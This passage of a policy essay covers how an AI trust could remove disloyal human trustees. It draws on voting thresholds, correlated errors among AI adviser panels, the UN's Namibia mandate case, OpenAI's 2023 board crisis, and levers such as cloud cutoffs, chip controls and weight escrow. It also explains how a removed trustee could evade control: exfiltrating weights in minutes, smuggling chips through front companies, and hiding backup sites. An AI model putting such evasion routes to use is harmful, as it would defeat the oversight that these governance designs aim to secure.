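Human trustees are easier to investigate than the governing system Rost describes. An auditor can find a bribe or check who had access to a model without superhuman intelligence, as long as the accused trustees and their AI system can't alter the records. The specific grounds in the sample clause, such as unauthorised access and destroying records, would therefore be easier to prove than "any other serious breach", which could require the Panel to judge the AI's advice.

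Rost also argues that an override must not require more ability than its users have. For an AI trust, this means at least one way of removing trustees should work even if nobody understands the AI. Fixed terms meet this requirement, as would a rule that suspends trustees who can't justify a disputed decision without relying on their own AI system. But that rule would sometimes suspend trustees who had followed good advice.

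### AI advisers that make the same mistakes

Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. Even without a superhuman system, the removal bodies would probably use AI to search years of usage logs, so their votes would be only as independent as the AI systems they use.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of AI models that vote on the quality of answers. Nine models from different companies provided about as much information as two independent voters, and adding more than five made little difference. Each extra vote adds less information when the voters tend to make the same errors. In a standard approximation, *n* votes are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of every pair. At a correlation of 0.4, nine votes are worth 2.1, and no number of votes is worth more than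 2.5.

A vote among models can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

If every removal body bought the best model available, they could become more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The largest improvement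 was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but on that test the panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. In a removal case, an unanswered question could at least go to a human investigator.

Agreement between advisers also can't reveal an error they all share, because if their errors are consistent, there is no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). The average correlation between pairs of advisers doesn't show how often all of them are wrong at once, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). An inspector could test this directly by planting forged entries in a copy of the logs and counting how many every adviser misses. Both studies used questions with known answers, and trustees deliberately hiding evidence could fool the advisers more often.

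### Choosing bodies that fail for different reasons

A drafter can make a common cause less likely by choosing bodies that differ in several ways:

- Who appoints them. Two bodies of diplomats answer to the same governments. A body of diplomats and an assembly chosen by lot do not.
- Where they sit. A government can refuse visas to, search or arrest people in its own territory, so no country should host enough bodies to decide a case.
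- Who pays them. If the trustees approve every body's budget, they can weaken all five at once. A separate endowment for each body would prevent this.
- What evidence they see. At least two inspectors should have their own copies of the logs, and each body should be able to question both.

Formally separate bodies may still share interests. For example, ICANN's generic-names body includes companies that run domain registries, and its country-code body consists of managers who do similar work for national domains. A proposal that hurt registries could lead both bodies to oppose it.

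Greater variety also has drawbacks. Citizens and diplomats need more time than engineers to understand technical evidence, and every additional body with access to secret material could leak it.

### A lower threshold for suspension

Suspension can require fewer bodies than removal, just as it can rest on weaker proof. On the figures above, if any two of five independent bodies can suspend a trustee, they would suspend a guilty one 99% of the time. A hostile government could get an honest trustee suspended 8.1% of the time. If any single body could suspend a trustee, that risk would rise to 41%.

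Two bodies might abuse a low threshold by repeatedly suspending the same trustee. The terms should therefore bar a second suspension based on the same evidence and let the trustee return automatically if the other bodies don't vote for removal in time.

An assembly can't meet within hours, so an urgent suspension would depend on the faster bodies. If three of the five can act that quickly and two of them must agree, they will suspend a guilty trustee 90% of the time, with a 2.8% risk of misuse.

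### Bodies that do not answer or no longer exist

Under a three-of-five rule, a body that never answers has the same effect as one that votes no. The chance of removing a bad trustee falls from 94% to 82% if one body is silent, and to 51% if two are.

When some bodies are silent, replacing them with substitutes named in advance is safer than lowering the threshold. If two of the three remaining bodies could remove a trustee, they would succeed 90% of the time, but the risk of misuse would rise from 0.86% to 2.8%. A lower threshold would also give a government a reason to keep hostile bodies from meeting.

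The terms also need a way to replace a body that shuts down. At ICANN, changing the list of five bodies requires an amendment that the board proposes and the community approves. If one body shut down and the board proposed no replacement, all four remaining bodies would have to support any recall. The trustees of an AI system should not have this control over who can remove them.

### A combination for the nine trustees

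The terms below would replace the Council's vote in the sample clause. The Regulator is the attorney general or charity regulator where the trust is based, and the Protector is a person who serves a single fixed term.

12. **Bodies.** Five bodies decide on removal: the UN General Assembly, a standing citizens' assembly chosen by lot, the Regulator, the Protector and the Panel. The Panel supports removal if it finds a ground under term 4.
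13. **Suspension.** Any two bodies may suspend a trustee on credible evidence of a ground, even if the Inspector has not acted. One judge may act for the Panel. The suspension ends after 90 days, and nobody may use the same evidence for another.
14. **Removal.** A trustee loses office if the Panel and at least two other bodies support removal, or if all four other bodies do. Removing more than two trustees within 12 months needs four bodies.
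15. **Silence.** Each body must vote within 14 days of the Panel's decision. If it does not, a substitute named in advance has seven days to vote. If neither votes, the body does not count as supporting removal. If the Tribunal certifies that a body no longer exists, the substitute takes its place.

Suppose the five accused trustees are guilty and each body independently has an 80% chance of supporting removal. At least four bodies agree 74% of the time, which is enough to remove all five trustees. In another 12% of cases, there is enough support to remove only two, which leaves four honest trustees and three guilty ones. The terms would have to specify which two to remove, perhaps those against whom the Panel found the strongest evidence. In the remaining 14%, all five stay.

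An ordinary three-of-five rule would remove them 94% of the time. The Panel's special role lowers that figure, but it gives accused trustees a hearing that three other bodies can't ignore. It also reduces the risk of wrongly removing one or two trustees from 0.86% to 0.53%. The risk of wrongful mass removal is about 0.05%.

The combination works less well if the five are serving the United States and the trust is based in California. The General Assembly meets in New York, and many of its members depend on American aid or protection. If removal required a majority of all 193 members, it would take 97 votes, more than the 93 that suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council. Without the General Assembly, the chance of removing all five falls to 41%, and the chance of removing at least two falls from 86% to 72%. If the attorney general also refused, the three remaining bodies could remove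 at most two trustees, and would do so only 51% of the time.

Basing the trust in a smaller country would separate the Regulator from the American government, but the Regulator's orders might then have less force where the machines are. Wherever the trust is based, the Protector and the Panel should work outside the United States.

All five bodies would still rely on the Inspector for evidence. If the Inspector has a 10% chance of missing or hiding it, and a second inspector has the same chance, the risk that both fail would be 1%, provided their failures were independent. Their failures would not be independent if both inspectors worked from logs that the accused trustees could alter.

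## A worked case: the United Nations and South Africa's mandate, 1946 to 1990

The UN has tried to remove a trustee before. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, as a trustee under international supervision. Between 1966 and 1971, the General Assembly, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice each concluded that South Africa had to leave, but it stayed until 1990.

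### A sacred trust without a supervisor

South African troops captured the territory from Germany in 1915. After the First World War, the victors agreed not to annex Germany's colonies outright. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, oversaw a system of mandates under which a country governed a former colony for the good of its inhabitants. The League's founding treaty called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation".

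South Africa's mandate, which the League's Council confirmed in December 1920, let it govern the territory as part of its own country. In return, South Africa had to promote the inhabitants' welfare "to the utmost" and report to the Council every year. It also agreed that other League members could take disputes about the mandate to an international court. The mandate could be changed only with the Council's consent, but there was no procedure for removing South Africa.

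The League dissolved in April 1946. The UN had a new trusteeship system with stronger supervision, and every other mandated territory either joined it or became independent. South Africa instead asked the General Assembly to let it absorb South West Africa. The Assembly refused in December 1946 and invited South Africa to propose a trusteeship agreement. South Africa dropped the plan to absorb the territory but would not accept trusteeship, and in July 1949 it announced that it would send no more reports.

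South Africa argued that the mandate had lapsed with the League. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice, and the court rejected this argument in *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950). It reasoned that the mandate existed for the inhabitants and for "humanity in general", so it did not depend on the League's survival. The court added that South Africa's right to govern came from the mandate, so South Africa could not keep the right while denying the duties.

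The judges advised, by twelve votes to two, that South Africa still had its old obligations and that the Assembly should now supervise its compliance. They found, by eight to six, that South Africa had no duty to accept trusteeship. They agreed unanimously that it could not change the territory's status alone.

The UN then offered supervision no stricter than the League's, but South Africa refused, and talks ended in 1959 without a result.

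### How Ethiopia and Liberia lost

Unlike an advisory opinion, a judgment in a case between states would bind South Africa. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa under the mandate's disputes clause. They asked the court to declare that South Africa had broken its duty to the inhabitants by practising apartheid, its system of racial separation.

The court accepted jurisdiction in 1962 by eight votes to seven. It held hearings from March to November 1965, with 14 witnesses for South Africa. On 18 July 1966, in *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*, it rejected the case on the ground that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. It did not decide whether South Africa had broken the mandate.

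The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* explains this result by distinguishing two kinds of provision in a mandate. Some gave benefits directly to League members, such as access for their missionaries, and any member could sue over those. Others set out South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants, which it owed to the League as a whole, so no single member could enforce them. The disputes clause let a state bring a case but did not give it the legal right it needed to win.

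Ethiopia and Liberia replied that somebody had to be able to enforce the trust, since the League's Council could not impose its views on South Africa. The court answered that it could not create a right just because one was needed, since that would be legislating. It also held that international law did not allow a member of a community to sue on behalf of the public. Judges have since taken a wider view of who can sue, as in The Gambia's case against Myanmar.

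The vote was seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie. Only 12 of the court's 15 regular judges sat, plus one judge chosen by each side, so one more judge could have changed the result. In a declaration attached to the judgment, Spender (1966) argued that the dissenting judges should not give their views on whether South Africa had broken its duties, because the court had not reached that question.

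Asian and African governments were dismayed. Records published by AALCO, their legal consultative organisation, include the complaint that after so much effort and expense the crucial questions remained unanswered.

### The Assembly ends the mandate

Fourteen weeks later, on 27 October 1966, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2145 by 114 votes to 2 (South Africa and Portugal), with 3 abstentions (Britain, France and Malawi). The resolution declared that South Africa had failed in its duties and had "disavowed the Mandate", which was therefore over. It also declared that South Africa had no other right to govern the territory and that the UN would take direct responsibility for it.

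In 1967 the Assembly created a council to run South West Africa until independence, but South Africa did not let it take over. The Assembly asked the Security Council for help, and the Council adopted three main resolutions:

- Resolution 264, in March 1969, called on South Africa to withdraw immediately. Thirteen members voted for it and two abstained.
- Resolution 269, in August 1969, set a deadline of 4 October. Eleven voted for it and four abstained.
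- Resolution 276, in January 1970, declared South Africa's presence illegal and its acts for the territory since 1966 invalid. It also told other states to avoid dealings that implied otherwise. Thirteen voted for it and two abstained.

Britain and France abstained each time, and the United States joined them in the vote that set the deadline. None of the three used its veto, but their abstentions suggested they would do little to enforce the resolutions. South Africa ignored the deadline. In July 1970 the Security Council asked the court what South Africa's continued presence meant for other states.

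### A power that no text mentioned

South Africa objected that the League's founding treaty had never given anyone the power to end a mandate, and that the UN could not inherit a power the League did not have. The court's answer, in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, came in four steps:

1. A mandate is a kind of treaty.
2. Under general international law, a serious breach of a treaty can justify ending it. A breach is serious if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose.
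3. This right exists even if the treaty doesn't mention it. The main exception is for treaty rules that protect people, such as humanitarian rules.
4. The Assembly had found both repudiation and violation, so it could end the mandate as the League's successor in supervising it.

South Africa pointed out that the founders of the League had left out President Woodrow Wilson's proposal to let inhabitants appeal for a different mandatory. The court replied that Wilson had assumed mandates were revocable and had only proposed a special procedure. It also quoted a 1918 pamphlet by Jan Smuts, who was South Africa's prime minister when the country tried to absorb South West Africa in 1946. Smuts wanted the League to be able to punish flagrant abuse "even to the extent of removing the mandate", though he was writing about other territories.

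Another objection was that the League's Council needed unanimity to act and gave the country holding the mandate a vote, so South Africa could have vetoed its own removal. The court held that removal cannot require the wrongdoer's consent. Its president, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, added that the League could have expelled a defiant member and then revoked its mandate. South Africa's lawyer had conceded this at the hearing.

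South Africa also wanted to present evidence that apartheid benefited the inhabitants, and to hold a plebiscite that it and the court would supervise jointly. The judges refused both requests, holding that South Africa's racial laws were public and violated the UN Charter whatever their purpose. But *Separate opinion of Judge Dillard* points out that the court relied on South Africa's refusal to report and accept supervision, rather than on these laws, to justify the revocation. That refusal was much easier to prove than harm to the inhabitants.

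The judges advised by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave Namibia. They also advised, by 11 votes to 4, that UN members had to treat its presence there as illegal and avoid supporting it. Members could not, for example, make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia or send consuls there. But they could recognise births, deaths and marriages that South African officials registered, because refusing would hurt only the Namibians.

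### The dissents

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice* (1971), the British judge rejected almost every step of the majority's reasoning. He argued that the UN had never inherited the League's supervisory role, and that this role had not included the power to remove a mandatory. In his view, the Assembly could only discuss and recommend, and the Security Council could not use its peace and security powers to change who had the right to govern a territory. He concluded that the mandate was still in force, although South Africa could not annex the territory.

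Fitzmaurice also denied that anyone had properly established a serious breach. He argued that the duty to report to the UN rested on the 1950 opinion, which did not bind South Africa. He added that no court had ruled on the effects of apartheid before the Assembly acted, and that the court had now refused to hear evidence on them. One can answer that South Africa had openly rejected all UN supervision for two decades, and a hearing would not have changed that. But the refusal gave South Africa an argument that a short hearing might have removed.

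The French judge, André Gros, also doubted the legal effect of Resolution 2145, though he thought South Africa should negotiate a trusteeship. Judges Petrén and Onyeama agreed that South Africa had to leave but thought the court had asked too much of other states, according to the court's summary, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971).

Five judges criticised the court's decisions about who sat on the case. The court had refused to let South Africa choose a judge, and had kept three judges who had dealt with the dispute as diplomats. One of the three had helped to draft a Security Council resolution on the dispute.

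Only four judges sat in both 1966 and 1971. Fitzmaurice and Gros moved from the majority to the minority, and Padilla Nervo and Forster moved the other way. The two rulings answered different questions, but changes in membership had clearly made the court more willing to act against South Africa.

### Why South Africa stayed until 1990

South Africa rejected the opinion. The Security Council could have imposed sanctions to enforce it, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed mandatory sanctions over Namibia in 1975, 1976 and 1981. They had investments in southern Africa and saw South Africa as an ally against the Soviet Union. In 1977 the Council did impose an arms embargo, mainly because of apartheid and South Africa's attacks on its neighbours.

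The South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO) had been fighting South African rule since August 1966. It gained bases in Angola after that country became independent in 1975. South Africa sent troops into Angola, and Cuba sent troops to defend the new government.

In September 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for a ceasefire and UN-supervised elections in Namibia. South Africa accepted it in principle but delayed for a decade. From 1981 the United States supported linking Namibia's independence to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola, which gave South Africa another reason to wait.

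Heavy fighting in southern Angola in 1987 and 1988 ended without a clear victory, and Cuban forces advanced towards the Namibian border. On 22 December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed a settlement under which South Africa would carry out the UN plan and about 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola by July 1991. SWAPO won the elections of November 1989 with 57% of the vote, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

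Accounts differ on what did most to bring about South Africa's withdrawal from Namibia. In *Visions of Freedom* (2013), Piero Gleijeses, a historian who worked in Cuban archives, gives much of the credit to the Cuban advance. In *High Noon in Southern Africa* (1992), Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated the settlement, argues that linking the withdrawal to Cuba's from Angola gave South Africa something in return for leaving. These accounts are partly compatible, since the Cuban advance made the war more costly and the link made leaving easier to defend at home.

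Money also mattered. Foreign banks stopped renewing South Africa's loans in 1985, and the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986. Both were mainly responses to apartheid inside South Africa, so it is hard to say how much they affected its decision on Namibia. The Soviet Union also wanted to spend less on African wars.

The legal removal did not force South Africa out, but it arguably affected what happened next. Other governments refused to recognise the administrations that South Africa set up in Namibia, and when South Africa finally wanted to leave, it could follow an existing UN plan.

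### What a drafter can take from the case

The mandate let Ethiopia and Liberia take South Africa to court, but it didn't say they could enforce duties owed to everyone. The same gap could protect the five trustees accused of serving one government. They could accept the Tribunal's authority but argue that no single country could sue, because they owed their duties to humanity. The trust's terms should give named parties the right to enforce those duties.

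The text should also include the power to remove a trustee. The court found an unwritten power in 1971, but two judges did not accept that the UN had validly used one, and other judges might have agreed with them. The sample clause states who can remove a trustee and on what grounds, but it does not yet stop a removed trustee from claiming control on some other basis. South Africa claimed at different times that it could stay because of conquest, long occupation and the inhabitants' wishes.

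The Assembly showed that nearly every government wanted South Africa removed, the Security Council could give orders that bound UN members, and the court answered South Africa's legal objections. But the three bodies acted one after another over almost five years, and the governments best able to enforce the result were unwilling to. The combination proposed for the nine trustees starts with the Panel's decision, which can supply the reasons, and each body must vote within 14 days of it.

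Even the court's opinion came early in the delay:

| Event | Time since the Assembly ended the mandate |
|---|---|
| Security Council first calls for withdrawal | 2 years 5 months |
| Court advises that South Africa must leave | 4 years 8 months |
| Security Council approves an election plan | 11 years 11 months |
| South Africa signs the settlement | 22 years 2 months |
| Namibia becomes independent | 23 years 5 months |

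A drafter should therefore assume that a trustee may keep control for years after losing office. The terms below address the legal side of that problem. The Public Advocate in them is the one suggested earlier for a special tribunal.

16. **Standing.** Any state, any trustee and the Public Advocate may ask the Tribunal to enforce any duty in these terms, including duties owed to humanity as a whole. They do not have to show any harm to themselves.
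17. **No other title.** A trustee who loses office may not claim control of the system on any other ground, including ownership, long possession or the wishes of its users.
18. **Lost supervisors.** If the Inspector or the Tribunal ceases to exist, a successor named in advance takes over its powers. The trustees' duties continue in the meantime.
19. **Acts after removal.** Anything a removed trustee does with the system has no legal effect under these terms, except routine acts that users relied on in good faith.

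Term 19 follows the court's exception for births and marriages. For example, if a hospital used the system to schedule operations after a removal, its patients should not lose their appointments because the wrong trustees were in charge.

The terms should also list exactly what the trustee holds. South Africa kept Walvis Bay, Namibia's main port, until 1994, claiming it had never been part of the mandate. The trustee of an AI system could similarly claim that a newer model or a backup copy was not part of the trust.

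### Where the analogy breaks down

South Africa was a state with an army, while the nine trustees are individuals who need electricity, chips and staff. If the country where they work wanted to remove them, its police could probably do so within a day. The South African case is more relevant if that country's government is protecting them.

South Africa's main breaches were also public. Anyone could read its racial laws, and its refusal to report was on record. The five trustees would hide what they were doing, so establishing the facts could take longer than it did for South West Africa.

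A delay in removing an AI trustee could also do permanent harm. Namibians suffered under South African rule for 23 years after the mandate ended, but they could still take over governing the territory in 1990. Trustees who kept an AI system for even one year after their removal could copy it, or help a government gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

Finally, the Namibians could elect a government to take over from their trustee, so independence ended the trust. Humanity has no such government to take over an AI system, so it would need another trustee. The UN created a council in 1967 to replace South Africa as trustee, but the council never governed Namibia.

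## Making a removal take effect: data centres, chips and staff

A removal can also fail within days. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and used it on 17 November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The support of the people who built and paid for OpenAI's systems was enough to keep Altman in place, whereas South Africa needed an army to stay in Namibia for 23 years after the UN ended its mandate.

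### How staff and Microsoft reversed the dismissal

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* gave new details in May 2026. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, had collected evidence against Altman for about a year and put it in a 52-page document. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said the directors then heard that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has ruled on whose account is right.

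Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring them over (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That is about $36 million per OpenAI employee. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

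Helen Toner, a third director, testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage". Sutskever changed sides because he feared that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". Microsoft then helped decide who would oversee Altman. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others, though the outgoing board formally appointed the new board.

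The staff may have been right to oppose Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors had an interest in that conclusion, since they owed their seats to his return. Even if the staff corrected a hasty decision, they could have blocked a well-founded one in the same way.

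The old board also did little to win people over. It had said publicly that Altman was not "consistently candid", and Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer when he asked for more detail. WilmerHale found that the board gave key stakeholders no advance notice and did not expect to destabilise the company.

Staff may have less power in future if AI systems can do their work, a danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. If a removed trustee's AI agents kept the system running, the trustee might not care that 800 employees had resigned, and it would matter more who could cut off the trustee's access.

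### What a removed trustee still holds

A removed trustee may still have passwords, copies of the model, buildings full of chips, loyal staff and money. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the people named are willing to act.

| What the trustee still holds | Who could withhold or recover it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Access credentials | Whoever manages the accounts, often a cloud provider | Minutes |
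| Rented data centres | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours |
| The trustee's own data centres | The power supplier or the host country's police | At once for power, unless there are generators; hours to days for police |
| Model weights | Police, for copies on known machines | Hours to days; perhaps never for hidden copies |
| Staff | The staff themselves, if successors can persuade them | Days to weeks |
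| Money | Banks, usually under a court order | Hours to days |
| Access to new chips | Chip companies and governments that control exports | Immediate refusal, but months or years to have much effect |

Cloud providers can act quickly and precisely, because they can close one customer's account without disturbing the others. They could do this to leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which get most of their computing power from large cloud companies, according to the research group Epoch AI. However, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A provider that cut off a paying customer without a contractual right to do so could face an enormous claim for damages.

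Weights are the hardest thing to recover because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. Police who arrive an hour after a suspension could seize every machine in the building and still miss a copy that had already been sent elsewhere.

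### Cutting power and cutting off chips

Cutting the electricity stops a data centre at once, or when its backup generators run out of fuel. Some AI data centres also have their own gas turbines, so the fuel supplier would have to cooperate too. A power cut stops the trustee from misusing the system, but it also cuts off hospitals that use the system and any other customers in the building.

Withholding chips would take effect much more slowly, but chips are harder to replace. According to Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, Nvidia designs 94% of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes over 90% of the advanced chips those designs require, and South Korea's SK Hynix supplies 62% of their specialist memory. The Nvidia figure is probably too high, because it counts only graphics processors and leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. But if all three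 companies refused to supply a trustee, directly or through others, the trustee would struggle to find enough advanced chips.

Refusing to sell a trustee new chips still leaves it with the ones it has. If the trustee starts with as much computing power as its nearest rival, and the rival's doubles every year, the trustee would have half as much as the rival after one year and a quarter after two. That might eventually make the trustee's system obsolete, but by then the system would have given the favoured government most of what it wanted.

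### Laws on tracking and restricting chips

The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, and in 2026 it loosened and then tightened those controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain exports to China with case-by-case review. In November, the government required licences for exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and barred China from renting large quantities of chips that it is not allowed to buy. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes these rules and expects Congress to pass three related bills by the end of the year.

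The rule on renting is the most useful precedent for an AI trust, because it restricts who can use chips without anyone having to move or alter them. A government could similarly forbid cloud companies from serving a trustee who had been removed.

The Chip Security Act, a bill under discussion, is about finding out where chips are. Its sponsors want it in the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose among several methods, such as inspections or a timed signal.

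The timed signal works because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from a computer at a known location within a thousandth of a second, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says a software update would be enough.

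The chip companies' trade association publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

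The bill would do little against the five trustees accused of serving one government. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to a data centre in California. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Reuters reported that Foster originally wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, but under the current text the bill cannot be read as requiring a "kill switch". The omission is sensible, because anyone who captured such a switch could disable other people's systems too.

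### Ways around these controls

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang (2026) told the senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing them to China, but McGuire found Huang's answers evasive.

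Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A removed trustee could use a front company to get chips in the same way, and inspections might not uncover it. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for by moving chips in advance, and argues for random ones.

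A trustee who already has a trained model needs far fewer chips than a country trying to build an industry. Epoch AI estimates that at least tens of thousands of chips reached China illegally in 2025, far fewer than the millions that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the largest American ones. The trillion-parameter model above would fit in the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. If each copy used twice that many chips to leave room for working memory, 20,000 smuggled chips could run 400 copies at once.

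The trustee could also prepare a backup site in a friendly country. If the favoured government hosted it, local police would protect it, and other governments could respond only with trade sanctions or sabotage.

Anyone, including a removed trustee, can also download a fairly good replacement for the trust's AI, because the best models with freely available weights trail the best closed ones by only some months. Cutting off a trustee's access therefore takes away at most that lead, though the lead is longer if the trustee's best model is unreleased. Even a short lead could be decisive in a military crisis. Open models also make a removal less disruptive, because a hospital, for example, could switch to one while the trust's system was paused.

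However, many users could not switch to another model quickly. They may have built their software around one system, and a less capable model may make errors they have not learned to expect. A removal holder may hesitate to act if it knows that cutting off the trustee will also cut off hospitals. This gives a guilty trustee a reason to make as many essential services as possible depend on the system.

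### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much harsher form of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligent AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. States that expect this sabotage would have little reason to try.

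Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe states deterring each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states should make these steps known in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

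If the five trustees were serving the United States, China could in principle threaten to attack the data centre unless they left. The threat might persuade Washington to stop protecting them. But an attack would destroy a system held in trust for everyone, and the five could restart it from a hidden copy.

Critics doubt that the threat would keep the peace. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear trigger and near-certain retaliation, but that nobody can say exactly which AI project would justify an attack or whether the attack would succeed. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that a government might miss a dangerous project or mistake an ordinary one for a threat. A country might also respond to the bombing of a data centre with its own missiles, whatever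 the attacker had announced beforehand.

Defenders can reply that deterrence has survived unclear limits before, that a project needing a vast data centre is hard to hide, and that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes it into a strategy. The last point seems right, and it gives the drafter of an AI trust a reason to offer a safer way to stop a disloyal trustee. A rival is less likely to attack if its own experts can check that the system has been paused.

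### Who really has the power to remove

Few governments and companies could apply any of this pressure. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could slow a trustee down over several years, but the United States could probably close most rented data centres within a day.

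The United States could therefore block a removal that every body in the trust had approved by ordering cloud companies to keep serving the five trustees. It could also force out honest trustees without a vote by ordering the same companies to stop. The American government would then hold the real power of removal, whatever the deed said. When it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, the order took effect abroad overnight.

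A company can have similar power. Microsoft had no right to appoint OpenAI's directors in 2023, but it supplied the computers and could employ the staff. It also had less to fear from OpenAI's collapse than the board did, since Nadella testified that Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. An AI trust should avoid licensing its technology to any supplier on terms that would leave the supplier better off if the trust failed.

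Spreading the system across countries would reduce any one government's power over it. For example, if no country hosted more than a third of the computers, none could stop the whole system by raiding data centres. But a removed trustee could then retreat to the most sympathetic country. Spreading the computers also helps less if American companies own them all.

### Preparing before anyone is accused

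A trust can get agreements from suppliers most easily while it is choosing among them and nobody knows whom a removal would hurt. A cloud provider could promise to cancel a trustee's access whenever the Registrar, the Tribunal official who handles vacancies, gives notice. In return, the trust could protect the provider from claims for damages. The provider should not have to decide whether the removal is fair, because that would give it a veto.

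A promise by other employers not to hire staff during a removal would have helped OpenAI's board, but such promises can break American competition law. It would be safer to guarantee the pay of the trust's staff and tell them promptly why the trustee was removed, though they would still be free to leave.

The successors also need a working model, which the removed trustees might delete or refuse to hand over. The trust can guard against this with escrow, in which outsiders hold something and release it on agreed conditions. Five custodians in different countries could keep an encrypted copy of the weights and split the key so that any three could unlock it.

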